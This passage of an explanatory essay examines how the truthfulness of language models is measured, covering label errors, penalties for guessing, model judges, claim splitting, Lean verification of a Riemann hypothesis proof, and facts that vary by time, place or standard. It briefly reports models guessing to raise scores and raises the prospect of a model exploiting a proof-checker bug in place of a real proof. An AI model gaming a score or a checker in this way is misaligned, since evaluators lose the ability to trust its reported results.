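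When questions have open answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong label, so the formula's second term nearly vanishes and measured accuracy is close to *a*(1 − *e*). In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many disciplines. It estimated that published, peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% of the benchmark's answers to these questions. If all of those answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71%. The published research may itself be wrong in places, so 29% is a rate of disagreement and may not be the exact rate of error.

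In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in one of its own benchmarks. Revisions like these may change a model's score even though its answers and the facts stay the same.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it, so Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty depends on a threshold *t*, which is stated in the model's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

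To see why, suppose the model has probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The model's expected score from answering is positive when its chance of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold *t*, zero when the two are equal, and negative when *p* is lower. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75, and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

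In the earlier example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 falsely, and declines the other 25. Suppose a second model is identical except that it guesses on those 25 and gets 5 right.

| Scoring rule | Declines 25 questions | Guesses on all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 60 | 65 |
| *t* = 0.5 (wrong answer costs 1) | 45 | 30 |
| *t* = 0.75 (wrong answer costs 3) | 15 | −40 |

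Teachers have long used similar schemes. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, 2025) recommends discouraging guessing with scoring methods borrowed from education research. The scheme only helps a language model that can tell roughly how likely it is to be right.

Penalties for wrong answers also make wrong labels lower a model's score more. If 6% of the labels on a set of open questions are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly gets 94 points out of 100 under plain accuracy. At *t* = 0.75, the model loses the point it should have earned plus 3 more for each mislabeled question, so it scores 76. An evaluator who wants to punish confident errors therefore needs more accurate labels than one who only counts right answers.

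The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which Artificial Analysis revised in October, penalizes incorrect answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. According to Artificial Analysis, scores run from −100 to 100, refusals are not penalized, and 0 means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, above which answering raises a model's expected score.

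The company also publishes accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, at 8%. A model that knows very little can still score well on this measure if it declines to answer most of the time.

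So the two figures have to be read together. If a model is right on 79% of questions and declines the rest, its net score is 79. If it guesses wrongly on the rest, its net score is 79 − 21 = 58. Its plain accuracy is 79% in both cases.

The lowest hallucination rate fell from 28% in November 2025, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, to 4% in 2026. The company removed the easiest questions and added new ones in between, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the fall is too large for those changes alone to explain. In November 2025, the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high as Claude 4.5 Haiku's. The most accurate models at that time did not lead on the net score because they tended to guess.

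The labels in AA-Omniscience come from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis generated the questions with an automated question writer based on a language model, partly to make them unambiguous. The access assumption therefore requires that the sources be accurate and that the question writer represent them correctly. The later correction of ambiguous or erroneous questions shows that at least one of these requirements sometimes wasn't met.

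### Models as judges

Lin and colleagues marked every answer in their main results by hand, which is slow, so they also trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, named GPT-judge, to mark answers. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and about 15,500 model answers that people had already marked. When they tested it on models whose answers were not in its training data, its verdicts matched the human ones 90% to 96% of the time.

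The judge agreed with people's labels on 89.5% of the human participant's answers. People had marked 94% of those answers as true, so a judge that called every answer true would have agreed more often. The 89.5% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Lin and colleagues' claim that the judge is reasonably robust. The problem gets worse as models improve. When most answers are true, most of a judge's mistakes will be true answers that it marks false, and overall agreement reveals little about whether it catches the few false ones.

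More recently, Ren and colleagues found 86.4% agreement between a judge and hand labels. Their figure concerns lies, so it does not transfer directly to factual accuracy. Both this figure and the earlier one suggest that a judge's errors may be at least as common as the label errors discussed above, and the two kinds of error add up.

How much a judge needs to know depends on what the evaluator gives it. Artificial Analysis's methodology page includes prompts for an "Equality Checker LLM", with a separate one for Humanity's Last Exam. This kind of judge sees the label and decides only whether the answer means the same thing. If the label is "Riga" and the answer is "the Latvian capital", the judge needs to understand little more than the two phrases. It relies on definite meaning and shared meaning, and takes the facts from the label.

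A judge that isn't given the correct answer has to rely on its own knowledge of the facts. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They asked language models to judge whether answers were correct, using 400 question-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers. Random guessing scores about 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1. The larger models averaged 0.633 on GPQA and 0.657 on SimpleQA.

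Those models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Judges built on the much stronger models of late 2026 would certainly do better, but the basic problem would remain. When a judge outputs "correct" without a label to check against, that verdict is one of the three kinds of claim the evaluation was supposed to test, so the evaluator has only compared one model's claim with another's. Their agreement is evidence of truth only if the judge is reliable, and measuring its reliability requires statements whose truth someone has established in another way.

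Such a judge can still be useful. If people carefully check a few hundred answers, they can estimate how often the judge errs and then let it mark a million more. But the estimate holds only for answers similar to the ones people checked. It will fail without warning if the judge and a new model have learned the same mistakes, because the judge will mark those mistakes as true.

### Splitting long answers into claims

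A judge faces an additional problem when the answer is long. Suppose a model writes, "Riga is the capital of Latvia. It lies on the Baltic and has three million inhabitants." One verdict on the whole text would be "false", because the population is wrong, and would hide the fact that everything else is right. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, a software library for estimating whether model outputs are true, follow the common practice of splitting an answer into separate claims. Here they would be:

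- Riga is the capital of Latvia.
- Riga lies on the Baltic.
- Riga has three million inhabitants.

Each claim has to make sense alone, so the language model that splits the answer replaces "it" with "Riga". Splitting can lose the connections between claims. If the answer had said that Riga is the capital *because* it lies on the Baltic, both claims could pass the check even though the explanation was false.

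An answer can be false as a whole even when most of its claims are true. Under the definition's clause for "and", a text of 20 claims is true only if all 20 are. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole text has about a 36% chance. In that case, a benchmark score of 95% is correct for the individual claims, but a reader who wants a biography without mistakes usually won't get one.

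After the text is split into claims, each claim needs a truth label. No dataset can contain labels for claims that a model has only just written, so Yaldiz and colleagues use an algorithm called SAFE, which searches Google for each claim and estimates from the results whether it is correct. They treat this estimate as the label, so the labels depend on which results the search engine returns and how SAFE assesses them.

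The library's own results give some reason for caution about search-based checks. Besides SAFE, it includes another such check, which was tested on trivia questions with reference answers. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The search-based check scored 0.672 on answers from a small Llama model and 0.779 on answers from GPT-4o-mini. A trained method that used only the probabilities the model gave to its own words scored 0.861 and 0.852, respectively. Looking things up therefore doesn't guarantee a good verdict, though SAFE may well be better than this particular check.

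On biographies, where SAFE supplied the labels, nearly every method scored between 0.64 and 0.72, including those that had scored much higher on trivia. Biographical claims may be harder to judge, or errors in SAFE's labels may have pulled every method's score towards 0.5. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking for verification and refutation separately

An ordinary judge has to output "true" or "false" even when it has no basis for choosing. Allen and colleagues tried an alternative called bilateral judging. They ask the model whether it can verify a claim and, in a separate request, whether it can refute the claim. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The two answers have four possible combinations, and the last column of the table shows how often each occurred for the larger models on SimpleQA.

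| Can verify | Can refute | Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | true | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | false | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | no verdict (contradictory) | 31.0% |
| No | No | no verdict (undecided) | 10.6% |

Half of the answers in the test were right, so a perfect judge would have put 50% in each of the first two rows.

The judge's verdicts were more reliable than before, but it reached fewer of them. On SimpleQA, macro F1 rose from 0.657 to 0.736, but the judge reached a verdict in only 58.4% of cases. Averaged over both benchmarks and all the models, macro F1 rose by 0.062 and the share of cases with a verdict fell by 45.6 percentage points. The procedure takes about twice as long.

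If we treat macro F1 as accuracy, which is only roughly right, the ordinary judge gets about 263 of the 400 SimpleQA cases right and 137 wrong. The bilateral judge gets about 172 right and 62 wrong and leaves 166 open, so it gives 91 fewer correct verdicts and 75 fewer wrong ones. Leaving those cases open is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is plausible in medicine and doubtful for trivia. Any sensible way of skipping hard cases would presumably provide some of this benefit, since the ordinary judge was not allowed to skip any.

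A "no verdict" result can be contradictory, meaning the model both verified and refuted the same claim, or undecided. Allen and colleagues interpret a contradictory result as an inconsistency in what the model has learned, and an undecided one as a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's models were contradictory in 59.0% of cases and almost never undecided, while Anthropic's were contradictory in 19.6% of cases and undecided in 30.4%.

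A contradictory result shows only that the judge is inconsistent. If a model both accepts and rejects "Riga is in Latvia", the claim is still true. An undecided result can reflect a problem with the judge or with the claim. One example is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The judge declined to verify it because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had arrived earlier, and declined to refute it because it is correct from the viewpoint of European history. More facts would not have settled the question, because the claim doesn't specify whose discovery it means and so lacks the definite meaning that the test assumes.

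Allen and colleagues built the judge into a system that draws logical conclusions. This system relies on another of the assumptions, that a sentence's truth value stays constant, but a language model may give different verdicts on the same sentence on different days. They therefore store the first verdict for each sentence and reuse it, which keeps the value constant within the system whether or not it is correct.

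### Statements that a computer can check

Mathematics probably offers evaluators their best access to truth. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. This check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

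On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the places where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read that much in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.)

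The communities worked through four questions: whether the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, whether the code compiles (meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors), whether the code proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid.

For the second question, dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. For the third, someone wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it. For the fourth, several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof.

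Others looked for loopholes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these, the axiom of choice, implies in Lean that for any statement, either it or its negation holds, so the system assumes two truth values. Sutherland also compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a tampered definition. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently repeated the main checks. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with the same theorem statements, which also passed.

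The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that language models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to wonder if a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this without being asked, but he had built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

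Lean's proof checker tests a learned system's claim against a standard fixed in advance. The checker is not itself a learned system, needs no labels, and does not share the model's mistakes. This works for statements that someone has both written in Lean and proved. A failed proof attempt does not show whether the statement is true.

A kernel cannot settle the first of the four questions, unlike the other three. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers.

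This slip would come to light quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. Accidentally writing a statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the proof may go through and every checker will correctly accept it. The checked statement can also differ from a paper's main claim without any slip. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

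Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one at a glance. This is harder when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

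The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof existed. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Rubinstein's verification page also explains why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. That explanation has to be in English because it compares a line of Lean with an idea that people have discussed in ordinary mathematical language since 1859, and a kernel can read only the Lean. One could ask a language model to compare them, but its answer would be a verdict from a learned judge.

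## Statements whose truth depends on time, place or standard

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have answers whose truth depends on time, place or standard, such as who the prime minister is, whether they need identification to vote, or whether a drug is safe. The Riemann hypothesis has the same truth value at all times and places, but a sentence that answers one of these questions may be true in May and false in June, or true in England and false in Scotland, and sometimes it has no clear truth value. Such sentences challenge three of the assumptions behind a fixed definition of truth: that a sentence says one definite thing, that it keeps its truth value, and that it is either true or false.

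### The same questions every day for ten weeks

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a benchmark made partly of such questions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple factual ones to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. At one answer per question per day, that makes 1,540 answers from each chatbot. People, not a judge model, marked the repeated answers against five criteria:

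- *factuality*: the claims are verifiably accurate and represent the evidence correctly;
- *transparency*: the answer admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion;
- *timeliness*: the information is current, or the answer warns that it may be stale;
- *consistency*: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is reworded;
- *civic responsibility*: on questions that matter to democracy, the answer is balanced and does not amplify misinformation.

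Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one broad answer, as if one nation's rule applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot clearly failed on consistency, and one did not give a coherent answer at all. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that these errors happen, but not how often they happen across everything people ask.

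The criteria of consistency and truth can conflict. If a benefit rate rises on 6 April, a chatbot that gives the old figure on both 5 and 6 April is consistent but wrong on the second day. A chatbot that changes its answer overnight may be correcting an earlier error, making a new one, or reflecting a real change. The evaluator can tell which only by knowing when the fact changed.

In an earlier trial by Full Fact, models changed their answers even though the facts had not changed. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions about a circulating claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact check, and asked again afterwards. They counted 39 major errors in five months. Every model that had said a fake photo of a Ryanair window was real corrected its answer after the fact check came out, but two Gemini models kept saying a fake image of Earth was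 real. Grok's answers about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, were more complicated. Grok first attributed an invented quotation to him, then dropped it and denied that he was the mayor, a denial that would have been correct until the start of 2026.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair objections to treating the 39 errors as a measure of what ordinary users see, but they apply in some form to any such test. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating its chatbot audits weeks later will probably produce different outputs, because of new reporting, system updates, and the user's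 location and language. A claim that a chatbot answers a question correctly therefore needs to include the date of the test.

### Facts that expire

The simplest examples of statements whose truth changes over time are about who holds an office. In BBC research covered by DIGIT, a technology news site, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the current UK prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. Benchmark answers also go out of date. A benchmark written in 2025 with "Keir Starmer" as the correct answer for prime minister would, by late 2026, mark "Andy Burnham" wrong and give a lower score to a model with newer information.

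Often only part of an answer goes out of date. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave the threshold for declaring political donations as typically £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for candidates. The figure for candidates was still right, but the threshold for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. The definition's clause for "and" requires both parts to be true, so the whole answer is false, although the chatbot could have copied it from a page that was correct when it was written.

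The truth of some sentences depends on more than one date. The same study included a claim that the Labour Party's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030. The £300 came from a report that was not about Labour's plans and that compared expected electricity bills in 2030 with those of July to October 2023. A saving is a difference between two bills, so the claim has no definite meaning until we know which earlier bill it starts from. Prices had changed since 2023, so the same forecast for 2030 would have implied a different saving if compared with a later bill.

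### Rules that stop at a border

A statement can also be true in one place and false in another. In work on a much larger test than Full Fact's, the Open Data Institute (ODI) found a model that wrongly offered the Sure Start Maternity Grant to people in Scotland, which has its own payment. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) introduced this test, which has 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about British government services, a field in which a wrong answer can do serious harm that nobody notices. A team can recheck every label by hand when the rules change if the test has 22 questions, but with 22,000 it needs a way to find which labels a new budget or law has made false.

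Voter ID is one of the topics in Full Fact's benchmark, and a short sentence about it, such as "Voters need photo ID at the polling station", can leave a lot unspecified.

| Election | Is photo ID needed at the polling station? |
|---|---|
| English councils, May 2022 | No |
| English councils, May 2023 | Yes |
| UK general election, July 2024 (all four nations) | Yes |
| English councils, May 2026 | Yes |
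| Scottish Parliament, May 2026 | No |

The first two rows differ only in time. The last two elections listed took place on the same day. Naming the country is not enough to establish whether a voter needs photo ID, because a voter in Glasgow needed it in 2024 to elect a member of the UK Parliament but not in 2026 to elect a member of the Scottish Parliament.

Fact-checks can also be unclear about which cases a statement covers. Full Fact's *Government not removing need to show ID to vote in some elections* (2026) responded to posts from autumn 2026 claiming that the government would require ID for social media but no longer for voting. The headline could mean that some elections require ID and the government is keeping that requirement, or that the requirement will remain in some elections but may end in others. A judge model marking an answer against the headline would need to choose one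 reading.

In the United States, election rules vary by state. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested chatbots with questions in English and Spanish, therefore establishes the right answers in a separate step called ground-truthing. When a question does not mention a place, the model's answer has to default to one. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* found that six chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news from regions where people read other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. The default place may also tend to be the one that English-language sources write about most.

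### Vague words

"This drug is safe" has some of the same gaps, since it doesn't specify for whom, at what dose, or compared with what. Even if we specify one dose a day for healthy adults, compared with taking nothing, a different problem remains. Suppose 1,000 mg is clearly safe and 2,000 mg clearly isn't. Adding one milligram never seems to turn a safe dose into an unsafe one. But if it never does, we can add a milligram a thousand times and conclude that 2,000 mg is safe too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time.

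As with the twin town of Valga-Valka, the T-sentence only repeats the question. Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, keep only two truth values by holding that there is a sharp boundary whose location we cannot know. On that view the definition is fine, but the evaluator cannot always tell which side of the boundary a case falls on. Most people find it hard to believe that the way we use the word "safe" fixes a boundary to the milligram.

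Evaluators of health answers tend to use grades. The BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports that reviewers in a study published in *BMJ Open* rated half of chatbots' answers to such questions as "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. With only two labels, someone would have had to choose one for the "somewhat" problematic answers, and the reported share of problematic answers would have depended heavily on that choice.

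### True by which standard?

"People born on 1 August are Leos" is true in astrology. It may be true outside astrology too, if "Leo" just means someone born between certain dates. "Leos are natural leaders" is true in astrology but false by TruthfulQA's literal standard. Similarly, "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is a correct answer in a literature quiz but false as a statement about the real residents of Victorian London.

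A prefix usually fixes this. "According to astrology, Leos are natural leaders" is literally true, and so is "In Conan Doyle's stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". A prefix also handles details that the stories leave out, such as whether Holmes was born on a Tuesday. A structure, in Tarski's later sense, would have to make "Holmes was born on a Tuesday" either true or false, so no single structure represents the stories faithfully. With the prefix, "In the stories, Holmes was born on a Tuesday" and "In the stories, Holmes was not born on a Tuesday" are both false. We can still use only two truth values, provided that we don't treat the second sentence as the negation of the first.

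Contested political claims are harder because people seldom say which standard they are using. The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) describes a test of 100 questions meant to catch falsehoods from the left and the right. One question asks what share of US households with children have at least one child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer marked correct is less than 1%, based on a US Department of Agriculture figure of 0.19%, and every chatbot chose it.

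The answer is correct for the question as written. But the test treats much higher figures in the media as falsehoods, and those figures often measure something else. The same department also counts households that had trouble affording adequate food at some time in the year, and that share is many times larger. "Child hunger is rare in America" can therefore be true by the daily measure and false by the yearly one. A politician who quotes the yearly figure is wrong if they present it as the share of children who are hungry today, but not if they present it as a yearly figure. If the test counted both uses as left-wing falsehoods, its results would reflect its choice of definition.

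### Three repairs and what they cost

**Adding what is missing.** The first repair is to put the time, the place and whatever else matters into the sentence: "At the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, voters needed photo ID at the polling station." This sentence is false and will stay false whatever any parliament does later. Alternatively, we can leave the sentence alone and put the missing parts into the definition:

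"Voters need photo ID at the polling station" is true *at election e* if and only if people who vote at a polling station in *e* must show photo ID.

Either way, the definition stays fixed and every case has one of two values. The evaluator has to know which details matter and keep a label for each combination. Someone who asks "Do I need ID to vote?" has not said which election they mean, so the evaluator must specify one before scoring a plain "yes". The best answer gives each case, with "yes" for a UK general election and for English council elections, and "no" for Scottish Parliament elections. An evaluator can check each part separately. In complaining about missing caveats, Full Fact is in effect asking for answers like this.

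**Degrees of truth.** The second repair gives each sentence a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the simplest system, "not A" gets 1 minus the value of A, and "A and B" gets the lower of the two values. If "1,000 mg is safe" has the value 1, and the value falls by 0.001 with each additional milligram, then each step of the sorites argument, "if this dose is safe, so is a dose 1 mg larger", has the value 0.999 on the standard rule for "if". Every step is almost true, which explains well why the argument is tempting, but a thousand steps lead to a false conclusion.

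Intermediate truth values have considerable drawbacks. "1,500 mg is safe" has the value 0.5, and so does its negation, so "1,500 mg is safe and 1,500 mg is not safe" is also half true, when it ought to be plainly false. A probability would avoid this problem, since the probability of a contradiction is always 0, but, as with TruthfulQA's truth scores, it fits only cases where there is still a fact to find out. Also, nothing about the drug shows that the truth value is 0.5 rather than 0.45.

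In practice, fact-checkers use a few grades. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has six, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings for more than 6,000 claims from an 18-year period. These ratings measure more than truth. A claim can get a lower grade because it leaves out context, and "Pants on Fire" means that a claim is ridiculous as well as false. A model that rates a claim "False" when PolitiFact rated it "Pants on Fire" has therefore predicted the wrong grade, but it has correctly judged that the claim is false.

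The third repair gives some sentences a third value, neither true nor false. The clause for "not" must then change so that "not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and neither if A is neither. If "1,500 mg is safe" is neither, then in the most common system "1,500 mg is safe or it isn't" is also neither, though it looks like a truth of logic. We can make it true by calling a sentence true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the boundary between safe and unsafe doses. But then an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is.

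The third value, "neither", also causes a problem for the T-sentences. If "1,500 mg is safe" is neither, then the claim that it is true seems to be false. The left side of the T-sentence is then false while the right side is neither, so the two sides no longer match. We could make the left side neither as well, but then we couldn't correctly say that the sentence isn't true, which was the point of introducing the third value. In practice, someone also has to decide where "true" ends and "neither" begins, and that boundary is vague too.

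The table below shows what each repair does to the bare sentence "Voters need photo ID at the polling station", as stated in May 2026. The row on degrees uses the share of the UK population (about 87%) living in England and Northern Ireland, the two nations that require photo ID at council elections.

| Repair | For a voter in an English council election | For a voter in the Scottish Parliament election |
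|---|---|---|
| Add the election and date | true | false |
| Degrees of truth | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Third value | neither | neither |

Only the method in the first row helps a voter. If truth is scored by degrees, a chatbot that wrongly tells a Scottish voter to fetch a passport gets most of the marks. If the evaluator uses a third truth value, the chatbot gets the same mark for misleading the Scottish voter as for correctly advising the English one. The voting rule is precise, so methods designed for vagueness only obscure it. For time, place and most differences of standard, an evaluator can keep Tarski's definition and state the time, place or standard in the sentence being judged.

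Claims that something is "safe" are harder to score because their truth depends on the standard used. An evaluator can replace such a claim with an exact one, such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000 users had a serious reaction in the trials", and score that. This keeps the definition of truth usable, but the new sentence is not quite what the user asked about. It is often better to leave out borderline cases and test clear ones.

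### Who sets the standard?

Someone has to choose the time, place or standard that a longer sentence adds. Electoral law determines these details for voter ID, while the person who wrote the question about child hunger chose them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* commits the charity to the editorial standards it already applies to politicians and the media. The charity also publishes its questions and benchmark answers so that others can dispute them.

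Forum AI, a start-up that also presents itself as an independent check on AI companies, reports much worse results. Its *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a materially flawed answer to a question about the US midterm elections at 90%, based on 12,542 responses by four chatbots. "Flawed" covers factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets, so an entirely true answer can count as flawed. Forum AI calls the responses expert-judged, but according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the company's own AI model graded them, and experts helped to build that model. Forum AI's co-founder complained that model companies are "grading their own homework". An outside grader removes that conflict of interest but applies its own standard, which readers can assess only if the parts are reported separately.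 The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* does this, with separate scores from experts in 15 countries for factual accuracy, neutrality, balance and tone.

Governments can set a standard through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality". In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing both principles into contracts.

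The order supports its case with examples such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Supporters can fairly say that these are errors by any sensible standard. Critics point to the second principle, which names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and to the order's list of associated concepts, which includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the government was using its purchasing power to push its own views into models. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring, for example, is at least partly an empirical question. A model that reports the research accurately should satisfy the first principle, but its vendor might still worry about the second. Almost anyone could accept the demand for truthful answers, but it doesn't specify who decides when the evidence on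 a disputed question is good enough.

Companies have already made choices of this sort in training, sometimes without stating them. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that the training data, architecture and human feedback behind InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, each brought in a different understanding of truth, and that the system blends these conflicting understandings into smooth, confident statements. This is plausible, because web text favours what people repeat, prediction favours what fits the preceding words, and human raters favour what looks right to them.

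Their argument is an interpretation of how developers built the system, not an experiment on its outputs. A deflationist would answer that repetition, fit and approval are three kinds of evidence, good or bad, for the same thing, rather than three definitions of "true". But this answer works better for people than for InstructGPT, because a person who relies on what others repeat can usually say that popular opinion is sometimes false. Choosing different labels cannot settle whether InstructGPT's word "true" came to stand for anything beyond repetition, fit and approval, because that is a question about the model.

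## Whether a model means by "true" what its evaluators mean

A model trained on what people repeat and what raters approve may use "true" to mean "often repeated" or "likely to please". An evaluator who counts "true" outputs assumes that the model and the evaluator mean the same thing by "true", as well as by "Riga" and "Latvia". The evaluator has to work out what the model means from its behavior, because a dictionary records only how people use words.

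### Working out meanings and beliefs together

The philosopher Donald Davidson studied this problem for human speakers. In what he called radical interpretation, an interpreter meets someone whose language nobody has translated. Suppose that language were Latvian, and the speaker said "Līst" on several wet days and never on dry ones. The interpreter could propose a T-sentence: "Līst", as she says it at a given moment, is true if and only if it is raining near her at that moment. Tarski assumed that we already have correct translations and used them to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth for granted and used T-sentences to find the translations.

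Suppose an interpreter takes "Līst" to mean "It's raining". If a speaker says it on a dry day, she may have mistaken a sprinkler for rain, or "Līst" may just mean that water is falling. The sentences a person accepts depend on both what her words mean and what she believes, and the interpreter observes only the combined result. Donald Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to choose the meanings that make the speaker mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpreters had no alternative. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy paper on why models produce falsehoods, quotes his view that disagreement is "intelligible only against a background of massive agreement".

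Suppose a model outputs "Riga is in Estonia". Either it uses "Riga" to mean Riga and has a wrong belief, or it uses "Riga" to mean Tallinn and has a right one. Further outputs can settle which. If the model also outputs "Riga is the capital of Latvia" and "Riga lies on the Daugava", then reading "Riga" as Tallinn would make the first sentence true but the other two false, so the more charitable reading is that the model means Riga and is wrong about where it is. If it instead outputs "Riga is the capital of Estonia" and "The ferry from Riga to Helsinki takes about two hours", it is more plausible that the model means Tallinn. A test with only one question per city can't distinguish these cases.

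A model that outputs "true" for "People use only 10% of their brains" may believe the myth, or it may use "true" to mean something like "people often say so". The second reading becomes more likely if the same model, when asked directly, answers that people use all of their brains.

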